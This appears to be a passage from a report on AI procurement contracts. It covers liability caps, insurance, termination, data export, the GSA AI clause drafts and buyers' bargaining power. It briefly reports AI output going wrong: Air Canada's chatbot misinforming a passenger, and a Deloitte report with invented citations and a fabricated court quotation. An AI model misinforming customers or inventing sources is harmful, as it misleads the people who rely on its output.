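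Even if the buyer had proved its whole case, the contract would have capped its damages. Speed and Glass quote the clause in *Liability Caps and Exclusion clauses considered again by the TCC*. It limited delay payments to 10% of the implementation charges, and most other claims to the greater of £10 million and a year's charges. The clause described this as Tata's total liability but measured the year from the event behind "the claim under consideration". Lawyers can argue from those words that each claim has its own cap, so a buyer should state whether the limit applies once, per year or per claim.

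Delta's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike tests an exception. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta is seeking about $500 million, according to Law360's *Ga. Judge Trims Delta's IT Outage Suit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to either find the case weak or limit damages to a few million dollars, 2LT reported.

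The difference depends mostly on whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because a contractual cap generally doesn't limit liability for gross negligence in Georgia. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that the judge allowed Delta to try to prove it. Delta says that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as finding this enough for a claim at that stage. The judge assumed Delta's account was true without deciding whether it was. An AI vendor that replaces a model without running any tests could face the same accusation, and its buyer would want the release records to support it.

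### Smaller disputes over AI

Disputes over AI output have so far involved much smaller sums. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the airline's website chatbot had misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The company that uses an AI system therefore pays its customer first, and can recover the money from its vendor only if their contract allows it.

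In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte had used a generative AI tool in preparing its report on the welfare system, which cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The refund took months rather than years, probably because the mistakes were easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, whereas Tata and the Service needed experts to argue over the cause of each delay.

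### Insurance

The buyer in the $8 million example could insure the $7 million the vendor does not pay. Cyber insurance sometimes covers losses from a supplier's failure, but the insurer may dispute the claim. United Airlines also suffered losses in the CrowdStrike outage. Its insurer told a court that it owes nothing because others had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Southwest Airlines was still in court over a 2016 computer failure in January 2026, when the judge sided with the airline on which costs count as losses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas federal court hands cyber policyholders major win*.

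Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, prepared clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A hospital should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether a wrong note from an AI tool is an insured event. It can also require the vendor to carry its own insurance, which matters most when the vendor is a small integrator.

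A hospital's insurance does not change the vendor's incentives. An insurer that pays the hospital can usually sue the vendor in the hospital's place, but the liability cap in the hospital's contract with the vendor also limits what the insurer can recover.

### The vendors' case for caps

A vendor usually cannot tell how much a buyer stands to lose. One company might use a $1 million subscription to write advertisements, while another uses it to screen patients. The buyer knows what depends on the tool and can have people check the riskiest output, so it can often limit the damage more cheaply than the vendor can.

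One failure can also cause losses for many of a vendor's customers at once. If 500 customers each paid $1 million a year and one update cost each of them $8 million, a vendor with unlimited liability would owe $4 billion on yearly revenue of $500 million. It could not pay that or easily insure against it, so the customers would have to divide the assets of a bankrupt company.

Higher limits would also raise the price buyers pay. If the $8 million loss has a 1% chance of occurring each year, removing the cap adds an average of $70,000 a year to the vendor's costs, or 7% of the fee. A vendor that charges everyone the same price would pass this cost on to customers who could never lose that much. Justice Slaughter similarly warned in his dissent that companies would avoid state contracts or add a premium for unknown risks.

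These are good arguments for some limit, but they do not show that it should be twelve months' fees. In the testing example, a cap of three years' fees was enough to make the vendor take a precaution worth four times its cost. The arguments are weakest for losses that only the vendor could have prevented, such as those from an update it never tested. A buyer with some bargaining power should ask for a higher cap on those losses before asking for unlimited liability in general.

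### Which money terms a buyer can use

| Term | Seeing the breach | Proving it | Without the vendor's help | Affording it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime credit | Easy | Easy with the buyer's own logs | Only if the buyer may deduct it | Cheap, but worth little |
| Fixed sum for a missed test score | As good as the test | Good, if both sides agreed on the test | Yes, if the buyer pays afterwards | Cheap, if the buyer sends its notices |
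| General damages | Often late | Hard, since cause and amount are also in dispute | A court has to order payment | Mostly large buyers |
| Indemnity | Easy, as a claim arrives | Depends on the wording | The vendor must defend or pay | Cheap, unless the vendor refuses |

A buyer that hasn't yet paid can withhold money without going to court, unless the vendor sues. The clinic that pays $60,000 a year for dictation could pay $5,000 at the end of each month and keep $1,000 of it whenever the tool's score on the agreed recordings falls below the threshold. The deduction would do little to compensate the clinic for a serious mistake, but an integrator with 50 clinics on these terms would lose $50,000 for every month it left a bad update in place.

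## Ending the contract and moving to another vendor

A clinic can withhold $1,000 a month when its dictation tool misses the target, but that may not get the vendor to fix the tool. To leave, the clinic needs a right to end the agreement and terms that let it move its work to another vendor. The right is of little use without those terms, because a hospital that can leave on thirty days' notice but can't export its templates and corrections will probably stay.

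### Breach, convenience and break dates

A buyer can end a contract for breach, which American contracts often call termination for cause. The clause usually requires a material breach, meaning the vendor broke a term that matters, along with written notice describing the breach and a period, often thirty days, for the vendor to fix it. If a court later finds the breach too minor, the buyer is the one that broke the contract, and it may owe the vendor damages. Indiana ended its welfare contract with IBM in 2009 and did not learn for certain until 2016 that IBM's breach was serious enough.

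If a US agency terminates a contract for cause and the termination turns out to be unjustified, the standard federal terms for commercial products treat it as a termination for convenience, so the agency owes a settlement rather than full damages. Private buyers could ask for the same provision. The final GSA clause also helps agencies get evidence, because contractors must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

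A buyer can terminate for convenience without proving a breach, but it has to pay the vendor. A federal agency that ends a commercial contract this way pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable charges that the contractor can show resulted from the termination. For other federal contracts, *Part 49* (2025) of the purchasing rules provides a longer procedure, in which the contractor submits a settlement proposal and a separate section limits what it can get. Private contracts may be harsher for the buyer, as OpenAI's public terms are on unpaid minimum spend.

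A break clause lets a party end a fixed-term contract on a named date if it gives notice in time. Vendors can plan around a single date, so they may charge less for a break than for a right to leave at any time. But the buyer has to decide early. A clinic whose three-year contract has a break at month 18 with six months' notice must decide by month 12, so it can't use the break to leave over a bad model update in month 13.

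### What the buyer has to take with it

Unlike a customer leaving an ordinary storage service, who only needs their files back, an AI buyer has usually made several other things while using the tool, and some of them work only with that vendor.

| What the buyer has | Can another vendor use it? | Term to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, documents and finished notes | Yes | Export in an open format at any time |
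| Corrections, labels and links between records | Only with an explanation of the fields | The structure of the data along with the data |
| Prompts and note templates | After rewriting | Ownership, and copies outside the vendor's system |
| Test recordings and past scores | Yes | The buyer keeps them itself |
| A version of the model trained on the buyer's data | Rarely | A right to the training examples |
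| Agents with permissions and connections to other systems | Mostly not | A written list of every connection and rule |

The fifth row involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a buyer's own examples. The result is often a small set of extra parameters that works only on top of the original model, which the vendor keeps. The March 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause would have reserved customised models for the government's exclusive use while leaving the base models with the contractor. An agency that left would then have had exclusive rights to parameters it couldn't run without the contractor's base model. It would have been better off with the training examples, which it could use to adapt other models.

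The same draft was stricter on ordinary data. It required tools to export everything, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in open formats such as JSON or XML. The export had to preserve the relations between records well enough for another system to rebuild them. The June draft kept the principle but reworded it to call for enough metadata and schema information (the description of what each field means) to use or migrate the data. It also barred extra costs that would materially impair the government's ability to move.

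Vendors objected to both parts of that. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors should be able to use their standard export tools, that schemas can contain trade secrets, and that contractors should recover the cost of unusual migration work. Charging for unusual work is reasonable, since an export that only one customer wants takes real effort. The objection about schemas is weaker, because even a complete export can be useless without some description of its fields. A workable compromise would be a free standard export, a description of every exported field, and an hourly rate, agreed at signing, for anything else.

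Both drafts also required the contractor to delete government data when the contract ended, and to certify that it had. The Coalition objected that automated backups run on cycles and that the law sometimes forbids deletion. A greater concern for buyers is that prompt deletion may destroy the only good copy before anyone notices that the export is missing half its links. The deletion period should therefore start only after the buyer has loaded the export somewhere else.

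The remaining terms require the old vendor to answer the new vendor's engineering questions for an agreed number of hours, and to keep its service running at the old price while the buyer tests and approves the new one. For a clinic that pays $60,000 a year and needs 70 days to approve a tool, this overlap costs about $11,500 on top of the new vendor's fee.

Vague exit terms can lead to a court dispute while the buyer still depends on the vendor. In 2007, the drug company AstraZeneca signed a seven-year contract, worth about $1.4 billion, for IBM to run its computer systems in some 60 countries. AstraZeneca ended the contract early, alleging breach, which IBM disputed. The two had no agreed exit plan, and AstraZeneca's systems still depended on IBM while they argued. In 2011, in *AstraZeneca v IBM*, they asked the High Court in London to decide from the contract's wording what IBM still had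 to do during the handover and on what terms. An exit plan that both sides updated every year would have answered most of those questions in advance.

### Who pays to remove the old system

Removing a system also costs money, because someone has to disconnect it from other software, retrieve and delete the data, and restore the process staff used before. GSA's clause makes the vendor cover part of this cost, and the amount changed with each version.

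| Version | When the vendor pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Termination for cause over the "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable" costs, no cap |
| June 2026 draft | The same, but only after written notice and a failure to remedy | A percentage of contract value, left blank |
| Final clause, in force since 19 October 2026 | Termination for cause | 25% of the affected order |

The principles in the first two rows required a model to be truthful and politically neutral. Crowell & Moring noted that the March draft gave a contractor no chance to fix a violation. In June, GSA left the percentage for each contracting officer to fill in, as the law firm PilieroMazza pointed out. The Coalition complained that bidders could not price the risk with the percentage left blank. It also wanted contractors to pay only for their own faults, because an integrator's settings have little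 effect on how the underlying model behaves.

According to Will, the final clause drops most of the language on unbiased principles and applies the cap to the affected task or delivery order. Suppose an agency places a $2 million order, ends it for cause, and spends $700,000 removing the system. The vendor owes at most $500,000, so the agency bears at least $200,000. If the agency had split the purchase into two equal orders and only one went wrong, the cap would be $250,000. Agencies should therefore consider how to divide their orders before signing them.

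The cap is generous, since private buyers normally get nothing. But it applies only to terminations for cause, so an agency that leaves for something better pays for the removal itself. The March draft also never defined decommissioning, so a vendor could argue that the word covers dismantling the old system but not training staff on the new one.

### The New York police and Palantir's file format

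Palantir sells software that links records from many databases so investigators can find connections. The New York Police Department had used it since about 2012 and reportedly paid around $3.5 million a year. William Alden described how the relationship ended in *There's a Fight Brewing Between the NYPD and Silicon Valley's Palantir*, published by BuzzFeed News in June 2017.

The police department began building a replacement, called Cobalt, in mid-2016. It combined IBM products with the department's own software. In February 2017 the department decided to cancel Palantir's contract and switch by the start of July. It asked Palantir for a copy of the analysis that officers had produced with Palantir's software, and a key to translate that analysis into Cobalt.

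The police and Palantir disagreed over the analysis, meaning the links and conclusions that years of work had added, but not over the raw data, which the police had entered themselves. Palantir delivered a file in May but declined to provide the key, saying this would expose its intellectual property. By late June the department still lacked the full analysis in a standard format that would work with its new system. Alden relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and how the dispute ended is not publicly known.

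The police did well to build the replacement before giving notice, and a city department of that size could afford to run it. But they had no agreed definition of what they owned or in what form they would get it. GSA's March wording on rebuilding the relations between records would have covered this case almost exactly. The Coalition's objection to disclosing schemas is close to Palantir's argument nine years earlier, so this dispute will probably recur whenever a contract leaves the format open.

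For an AI buyer, the equivalent of the police analysis is everything the tool has inferred. A hospital's dictation product may have learnt that one cardiologist always uses a certain abbreviation for a particular drug. If that knowledge is stored in the vendor's format, the hospital can leave with every finished note and still have to train the next tool from scratch.

### The 2027 break in the NHS contract

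In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, gave a group led by Palantir a contract of up to seven years, worth up to £330 million, to build the Federated Data Platform. The platform runs on Palantir's Foundry software and combines information such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and bed numbers so that hospitals can plan. The contract has a break point in 2027, and critics want the government to end it then.

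Opponents' case against Palantir rests mostly on trust and dependence. In 2025 the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted against the company's role. Opponents point to its work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement, and fear that patients will withhold information from a system they distrust. Campaigners also object to secrecy. When NHS England first published the contract, it blacked out 417 of the 586 pages, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the exit terms.

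NHS England and Palantir respond that the platform has led to extra operations and helped patients go home sooner. The figures come largely from the organisations that run or sell the platform, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But if a good part of the gain is real, a badly handled exit would leave some patients worse off.

Few of these arguments address the practical difficulty, which is time. NHS England took about ten months to go from its contract notice in January 2023 to the award in November, and hospitals then had to connect to the platform. It would have needed to run a tender in 2026 for a replacement to take over smoothly in 2027. The earlier switch also gives some idea of the price. In June 2023 NHS England paid Palantir about £25 million for a transition contract to move existing work to the new platform, whichever company won the contract to supply it.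 Palantir won, so the money paid for a move between two Palantir contracts.

Dependence also grows as more hospitals adopt the platform. About 70 hospital trusts were using it by mid-2025, and each new one builds its own connections and trains its own staff. This makes the break clause more expensive to use every month, even though its terms don't change. If spending ran evenly at the maximum, an exit in 2027 would leave well over £100 million unspent, which would pay for a good deal of migration. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of what hospitals have built in Foundry another system could load, the same question the New York police had not settled.

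A buyer that wants to be able to use a break date should price a replacement a year before the notice deadline and have the vendor demonstrate an export by then. It might also wait to add more sites until it has seen that export work.

### How often buyers leave

The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found in a cloud computing investigation completed in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It blamed the low rate on technical differences between the services, the skills that staff build up on one of them, and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK customers' spending on basic computing and storage. Some customers no doubt stay because they are content, but with so few switching, providers have little reason to fear losing them.

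AI buyers switch vendors more often than cloud customers do, but switching is still uncommon. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its mid-2025 market update. Over the previous year, 11% had changed their language-model vendor, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had changed nothing. The 11% rate is at least ten times the cloud rate, although the two are measured differently, since the cloud rate comes from a regulator's count of customers rather than a survey of technical leaders.

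Usage records show more movement between models. OpenRouter is a service that lets applications reach many developers' models through one connection. Using its data, Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that applications commonly use several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, added data from Microsoft's Azure and found that the leading models change frequently. It also estimated that a 10% price rise reduces a model's use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. That is a fairly mild reaction, given that changing supplier can mean editing one line of code.

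They also report that models with published weights cost around 90% less than closed models of comparable measured ability, yet closed models keep most of the use. This is hard to explain if customers can switch freely. Benchmarks may miss differences that customers care about, or moving may be harder or more expensive than it seems. Both are probably true to some degree. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching, so their behavior is weak evidence of how easily a hospital could switch.

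### Europe's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets rules on switching between cloud services. They cover what the law calls data processing services, which include software rented over the internet, so they probably apply to hosted AI products.

The vendor may require at most two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It then has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running and help the customer switch. If meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible, the vendor must say so within 14 working days of the request, give reasons, and finish within seven months. The customer may extend the transition once. After the transition ends, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the vendor erases it.

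A hospital that gives notice on 1 March 2027 could therefore rely on the old tool for about 90 days, until around the end of May. That is enough time for its 70-day approval if the new tool is ready for testing in the first three weeks. If it isn't, the hospital can use the extension.

Since January 2024, the EU Data Act has allowed vendors to charge customers for switching only what the switch costs them. From 12 January 2027, vendors won't be able to charge for switching at all, and the ban includes egress fees. It doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer with eighteen months left may still owe a large sum. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, including those for heavily customised services. These rules would expressly permit proportionate early-termination penalties.

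The Act's rules on formats go further than most private contracts. The vendor must list the data a customer can export, including data generated by the customer's own use. It may withhold data about how its service works internally to protect trade secrets, but only where this does not impede or delay the switch. Palantir's argument about the translation key would have been harder to make under that rule. But only providers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers reach equivalent functioning at the new host, so an AI buyer gets its records and has to rebuild the system's behaviour.

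### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

Several 2026 papers argue that the old barriers to switching vendors are falling. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) count the connections a company has to maintain. Connecting 20 programs directly to one another takes 190 links, but only 20 if each connects once to a shared protocol, a common language for requests between programs. A company could then replace one supplier by changing one link. AI agents can also write the connectors and migration scripts that once took engineers months.

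Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they run a company that builds this kind of infrastructure. They claim the saving lasts only if the cost of checking results grows slowly as a task passes through more suppliers. They expect companies to remain tied to the systems that hold their official records, and they warn that the shared protocol could itself become a proprietary gatekeeper.

Cheap coding also lets buyers threaten to build their own tools. Software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026 as investors worried about this, according to Klotz. He thinks the worry is overdone for most applications. Building now looks attractive for simple utilities, such as a page that summarises meeting notes, and for custom tools that set a company apart. Companies still mostly buy regulated and mission-critical systems, such as a hospital's record system. Klotz adds that vendors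 use the same AI as their customers to raise switching costs, by fitting their products more closely to each customer's staff and routines.

The other camp focuses on what a buyer learns from using a model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant whose maker studies which suggestions programmers accept and tunes its checks to one family of models. If the maker switches to another family, it has to recalibrate those checks because the new models make different mistakes. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found something similar when it surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025. More of them were using five or more models than a year earlier, but they were growing reluctant to change the model behind an agent once they had built instructions and safeguards around it.

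Both views can be right because they describe different buyers. Besanson (2026) comes close to saying this in *The Inference Bottleneck*. Routing software, which sends each of an application's requests to one of several models in the format that model needs, may reduce switching costs over time. Buyers remain dependent on a vendor when their product relies on one model's special features, the amount of text it can read at once, or fine-tuning.

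The table illustrates the difference with rough, invented prices. The first buyer is a software firm that uses a model to summarise customer emails and pays per request. The second is the clinic with its dictation tool. Each spends $60,000 a year.

| Step in the move | Email summaries | Clinic dictation |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new service | $500 | $10,000 |
| Rewriting prompts or templates | $500 | $4,000 |
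| Testing and approval | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Training staff | $0 | $2,000 |
| Running the old service for 70 days more | $0 | $11,500 |
| Total | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of three years' fees | 2% | 17% |

The software firm will leave over a small price rise, but the clinic's vendor can charge about a sixth more than an equally good rival for three years before the clinic gains by moving. If coding agents cut the first two lines of the clinic's switching costs to $3,000, the total would drop to $19,000, or 11% of three years' fees. The rest is testing, training and overlap, which still require a doctor to read the notes and a committee to decide. A contract term that made the overlap free would save the clinic $11,500, slightly more than the coding agents would.

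So the optimists seem right about the cost of writing connections, but they seem to underestimate how hard it is to trust the replacement. A coding agent today could probably work out much of an undocumented file like the one the New York police received. But it could not be sure what an officer meant by an unexplained label, and the contract might forbid trying to decode the file.

Ease of leaving also affects how a vendor treats buyers who stay. Besanson studies a developer that sells access to its model and also competes with its customers' products, as Anthropic's programming tool competes with others built on Claude. The developer can give its rivals slower or poorer service. In his model this pays when

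α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is what the developer gains by drawing users to its own product. α is how much the model's service quality matters to users, m is the profit margin on the developer's product, s_U is that product's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the developer loses. Rivals pay price p, receive quality q, and are active in the market with probability ρ, while η measures how readily they leave when quality falls.

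If α = 0.6, m = 1, s_U = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the gain is 0.168. If p = 0.2, ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.8, the loss is 0.2η. Poorer service is then profitable for the developer as long as η is below 0.84, meaning that a 10% cut in quality drives away fewer than about 8.4% of rivals. An integrator that can move its requests elsewhere raises η for everyone, including integrators that never move. Because the model has a single developer and the numbers are illustrative, it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

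### Making the exit work

A buyer can end a contract for convenience without proving anything. To end it for cause, the buyer must prove a material breach, and the parties can argue for years over what counts as material. A clinic can narrow that argument by naming in the contract an event that lets it leave, for example three monthly scores below 92% on the agreed recordings within any six months. If that happens, the clinic may leave on thirty days' notice, get back any prepaid fees, and keep using the old service for free while it overlaps with the new one.

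To make use of a break date, the clinic should test a rival vendor's product in the quarter before the notice deadline, because without a comparison it will nearly always decide to stay.

The weak point of every exit is that the buyer needs the vendor's help. Only the vendor can export what is stored on its servers, and by then it has lost the customer. The buyer can give it a reason to cooperate by holding back the last two months' fees until the export loads. For the clinic that is $10,000, probably more than a good export costs the vendor.

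The clinic can also test the move once a year. It could export a hundred notes with their corrections and templates, load them into a rival's trial version, and check for anything missing or broken. That might take a day and cost $800. If half the links are missing, the clinic finds out before renewal, while the vendor still has a reason to fix them.

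## Which buyers get protective terms

A clinic can ask its dictation vendor for a free overlap period or a minimum test score, but the vendor has little reason to rewrite its contract for a customer that pays $60,000 a year. Large buyers do better, and the US government is among the largest. In 2026 GSA tried to make vendors accept its own AI terms. It published drafts in March and June and a final version at the end of September. The changes between versions give a fair idea of how much even a very strong buyer can get.

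### Three versions of one clause

GSA announced the March draft in an advance notice of an update to its schedule contracts and gave industry two weeks to comment. Vendors asked for more time, so GSA moved the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August.

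| Term | March draft | June draft | Final, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose, and the system may not refuse requests under the vendor's own policies | Only the purposes of the contract; no ban on refusals | No reported return to the March wording |
| Precedence | Overrides conflicting terms of the contractor and its AI suppliers | Overrides the contractor's conflicting terms | Overrides them, including click-through terms |
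| Foreign components | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms to makers of fully open models |
| Duties on suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI supplier | A separate clause for each of four supplier roles | Only for suppliers that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
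| Suspension by the government | Until performance issues are resolved | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Only after notice and a failure to remedy, up to a percentage the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The licence for any lawful purpose had the widest opposition. Vendors disliked it because it would have overridden the rules they apply to every customer. Civil liberties groups also opposed it. In joint comments with three other organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) warned that it could force vendors to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from working with the government. Baker Botts noted that the licence contradicted the draft's requirement for truthful answers, since a vendor may block some requests because its model answers them badly. Because vendors were not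 the only opponents, the licence's removal in June is weak evidence of their power alone.

The ban on foreign components was hard to apply to real products. As Baker Botts pointed out, an American developer might use training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan. In June GSA allowed incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components and published research, if they created no risk of foreign control.

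GSA first tightened the neutrality terms. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", so GSA could not simply drop them. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identifies neutrality as the only area where the June draft was stricter, because the draft dropped the words "commercial efforts". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that every current model sometimes gets facts wrong, so a contractor could breach the clause without being careless. It asked for a duty of commercially reasonable efforts, and the final text requires "reasonable efforts".

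The Coalition got several smaller changes too. It had objected to reporting every known departure from the clause within 72 hours, and the reporting duty now covers only material violations. The clause no longer applies to AI tools that contractors use only internally, and contractors' own data has better protection. But the Coalition did not get the wider exemption it wanted for AI built into ordinary commercial software. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to Will.

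All three versions included testing with the government's own benchmarks and seven-day notice of harmful changes. GSA broadened the right to suspend, probably on its own initiative, since no vendor gains from that. These rights mostly concern the government's own use of a system, and a vendor can honour them without changing the model it sells to everyone else. The terms GSA narrowed would have required vendors to supply a different model to one customer or face a bill of unknown size. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so matching comments to changes involves some guesswork.

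In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries about the remaining right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase officials could interpret in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy wording to pressure a vendor, though he considers the final version of the clause much less open to abuse.

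The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. GSA can therefore rescind it more easily than a regulation. An agency that has signed a contract containing the clause should keep its rights, but later buyers might not get them. Palantir had urged GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it has no authority to issue a governmentwide rule. Palantir can repeat that argument when rulemaking starts.

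### A promise the small supplier cannot pass on

Many federal vendors build their products on another company's model, so the government also needs promises from that company. It usually gets them through a flow-down, which requires the vendor to impose a term on its own suppliers. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every AI supplier's compliance. The June draft defined four roles, with a separate clause for each: the model's developer, the company hosting it, the integrator, and the company delivering the finished service.

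The new roles clarified the duties but did not give a small contractor more influence over its suppliers. Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor still had to get AI companies to comply when those companies had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a federal project. According to the Coalition, the major developers do not accept such terms from customers or sign written assurances for individual contracts.

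Baker Botts warned that a contractor could owe much more than the removal costs. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking an important condition can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each invoice. The White House budget office had already called compliance with its AI rules "material to contract eligibility and payment". Whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves, and filed 1,297 in fiscal year 2025.

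If a small company bills an agency $50,000 a month for a document tool, its invoices total $600,000 after a year, and its worst case is three times that, $1.8 million, before penalties. It would be liable only if it knew about the breach or recklessly ignored the risk of one. But a company that certifies compliance on behalf of a developer it has never questioned may struggle to show that it wasn't reckless.

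In the end, GSA made the flow-down requirement depend on who handles government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. In August, Nvidia complained that the June draft would burden publishers of open models who never see government data, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia benefits commercially from open models because customers need chips to run them, but its argument is sound, since a developer that publishes a model and receives no agency data can't leak any.

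The change helps some small suppliers more than others. If the document company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer handles no government data and doesn't need to sign anything. The company may still have to deal with the foreign-control terms, because only fully open models and open-source components are exempt from that flow-down. If the company sends each document to a closed model through an API, the developer handles government data, and the company still has to ask for terms that the developer refuses.

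Under the final clause, a developer's refusal has milder consequences for the contractor. The contractor must use best efforts in vetting its suppliers, and can show compliance through flow-downs, written assurances and records of its checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A small company that asked a developer for protective terms, was refused and kept the emails may therefore have done enough to comply. But the agency still has no promise from the developer, so much of the risk has moved from the company to the government.

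The Coalition proposed a better arrangement, in which GSA would negotiate government terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those that had accepted. Contractors could then choose from the list without negotiating. GSA is the only party in the chain with enough bargaining power to do this, and it has already shown that the approach can work by getting OpenAI to sign a federal edition of its agreement.

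European privacy law suggests that developers can accept some flow-downs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for someone else must bind its subcontractors to the same duties, and it remains liable for their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standard agreements that do this, and small customers get them without negotiating. Developers can accept a flow-down when every customer needs the same one, but they turn away individually worded requests.

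### Bargaining power in biotech and cloud contracts

Biotechnology has a longer record of contracts between small companies and large ones. In *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), Josh Lerner and Robert Merges examined 200 agreements in which a company, often a large drug maker, paid a biotech firm for research. Biotech firms with more money of their own kept more of the control rights the study tracked.

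This fits a theory by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. A research firm might run a project better if it held the control rights, but a firm without cash can't pay its richer partner to give them up. Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai later studied similar alliances. They found that agreements biotech firms signed when investors' money was scarce gave the larger partner more control and were less successful. The parties were also more likely to renegotiate these agreements once money returned. So the balance of power when companies sign can give control to the one less able to use it well, which may leave both worse off.

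In AI the large company is usually the supplier, and small buyers struggle to get protective terms because of the cost of negotiating an exception for each one. Suppose the clinic wants test scores after every update. The scores are worth $2,000 a year to the clinic and cost the vendor $500 a year to produce, so over three years the clause creates $4,500 of value. If negotiating it takes $8,000 worth of lawyers' and managers' time across both sides, the clause isn't worth writing. If fifty clinics used the same wording, the clause would create $225,000 of value for roughly the same $8,000.

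Cloud customers negotiated over similar terms a decade before AI customers did. For *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden interviewed people at more than 20 organisations, including providers, customers and law firms. The customers who got changes were mostly large ones, such as banks and governments, while small customers generally took the standard terms. Customers most often tried to change the terms on liability, service levels, security and privacy, exit, the provider's right to alter the service, and intellectual property, nearly all of which are still in dispute in AI contracts.

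Interviews with about 20 organisations cannot show how often buyers got protective terms, but they suggest that larger buyers had an advantage. The banks had another advantage, which a hospital could copy. A bank can truthfully tell a provider that its regulator forbids it to sign without a certain term, so the provider must agree or lose the sale.

### Joint buying, shared templates and compulsory terms

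Small buyers can gain bargaining power by negotiating together, as the Dutch ministries did with Microsoft. Nearly all American hospitals already buy some supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for many hospitals at once. These organisations get much of their income from vendor fees, usually a percentage of sales, so they have a reason to bargain for volume and price but much less reason to hold out for an audit right that might delay the deal. A group of hospitals that wants protective terms should tell its negotiator which ones it will not sign without.

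Shared templates need less organisation. San José, California, led the founding of the GovAI Coalition in 2023, a network of public agencies that publishes free documents for buying AI. These include a set of contract clauses and a fact sheet on which vendors describe their training data, test results and known weaknesses. A small town gets wording it could not have afforded to draft, and a vendor can answer many towns with one form.

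Hundreds of agencies have joined the coalition, but joining is easy, and the number of members doesn't show how many vendors have signed its clauses. San José uses the fact sheet in its reviews. Templates also don't cover tools that never go through a purchasing office, such as free ones that staff sign up for themselves.

The EU's model clauses for public buyers began with wording that Amsterdam drafted for its own purchases. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission published a first version in 2023 and revised it in March 2025 to match the AI Act. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Both are voluntary and leave out liability, payment and intellectual property. A city that attached either one to a vendor's standard contract would therefore require the vendor to meet testing and documentation duties, but the vendor's liability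 cap would stay in place.

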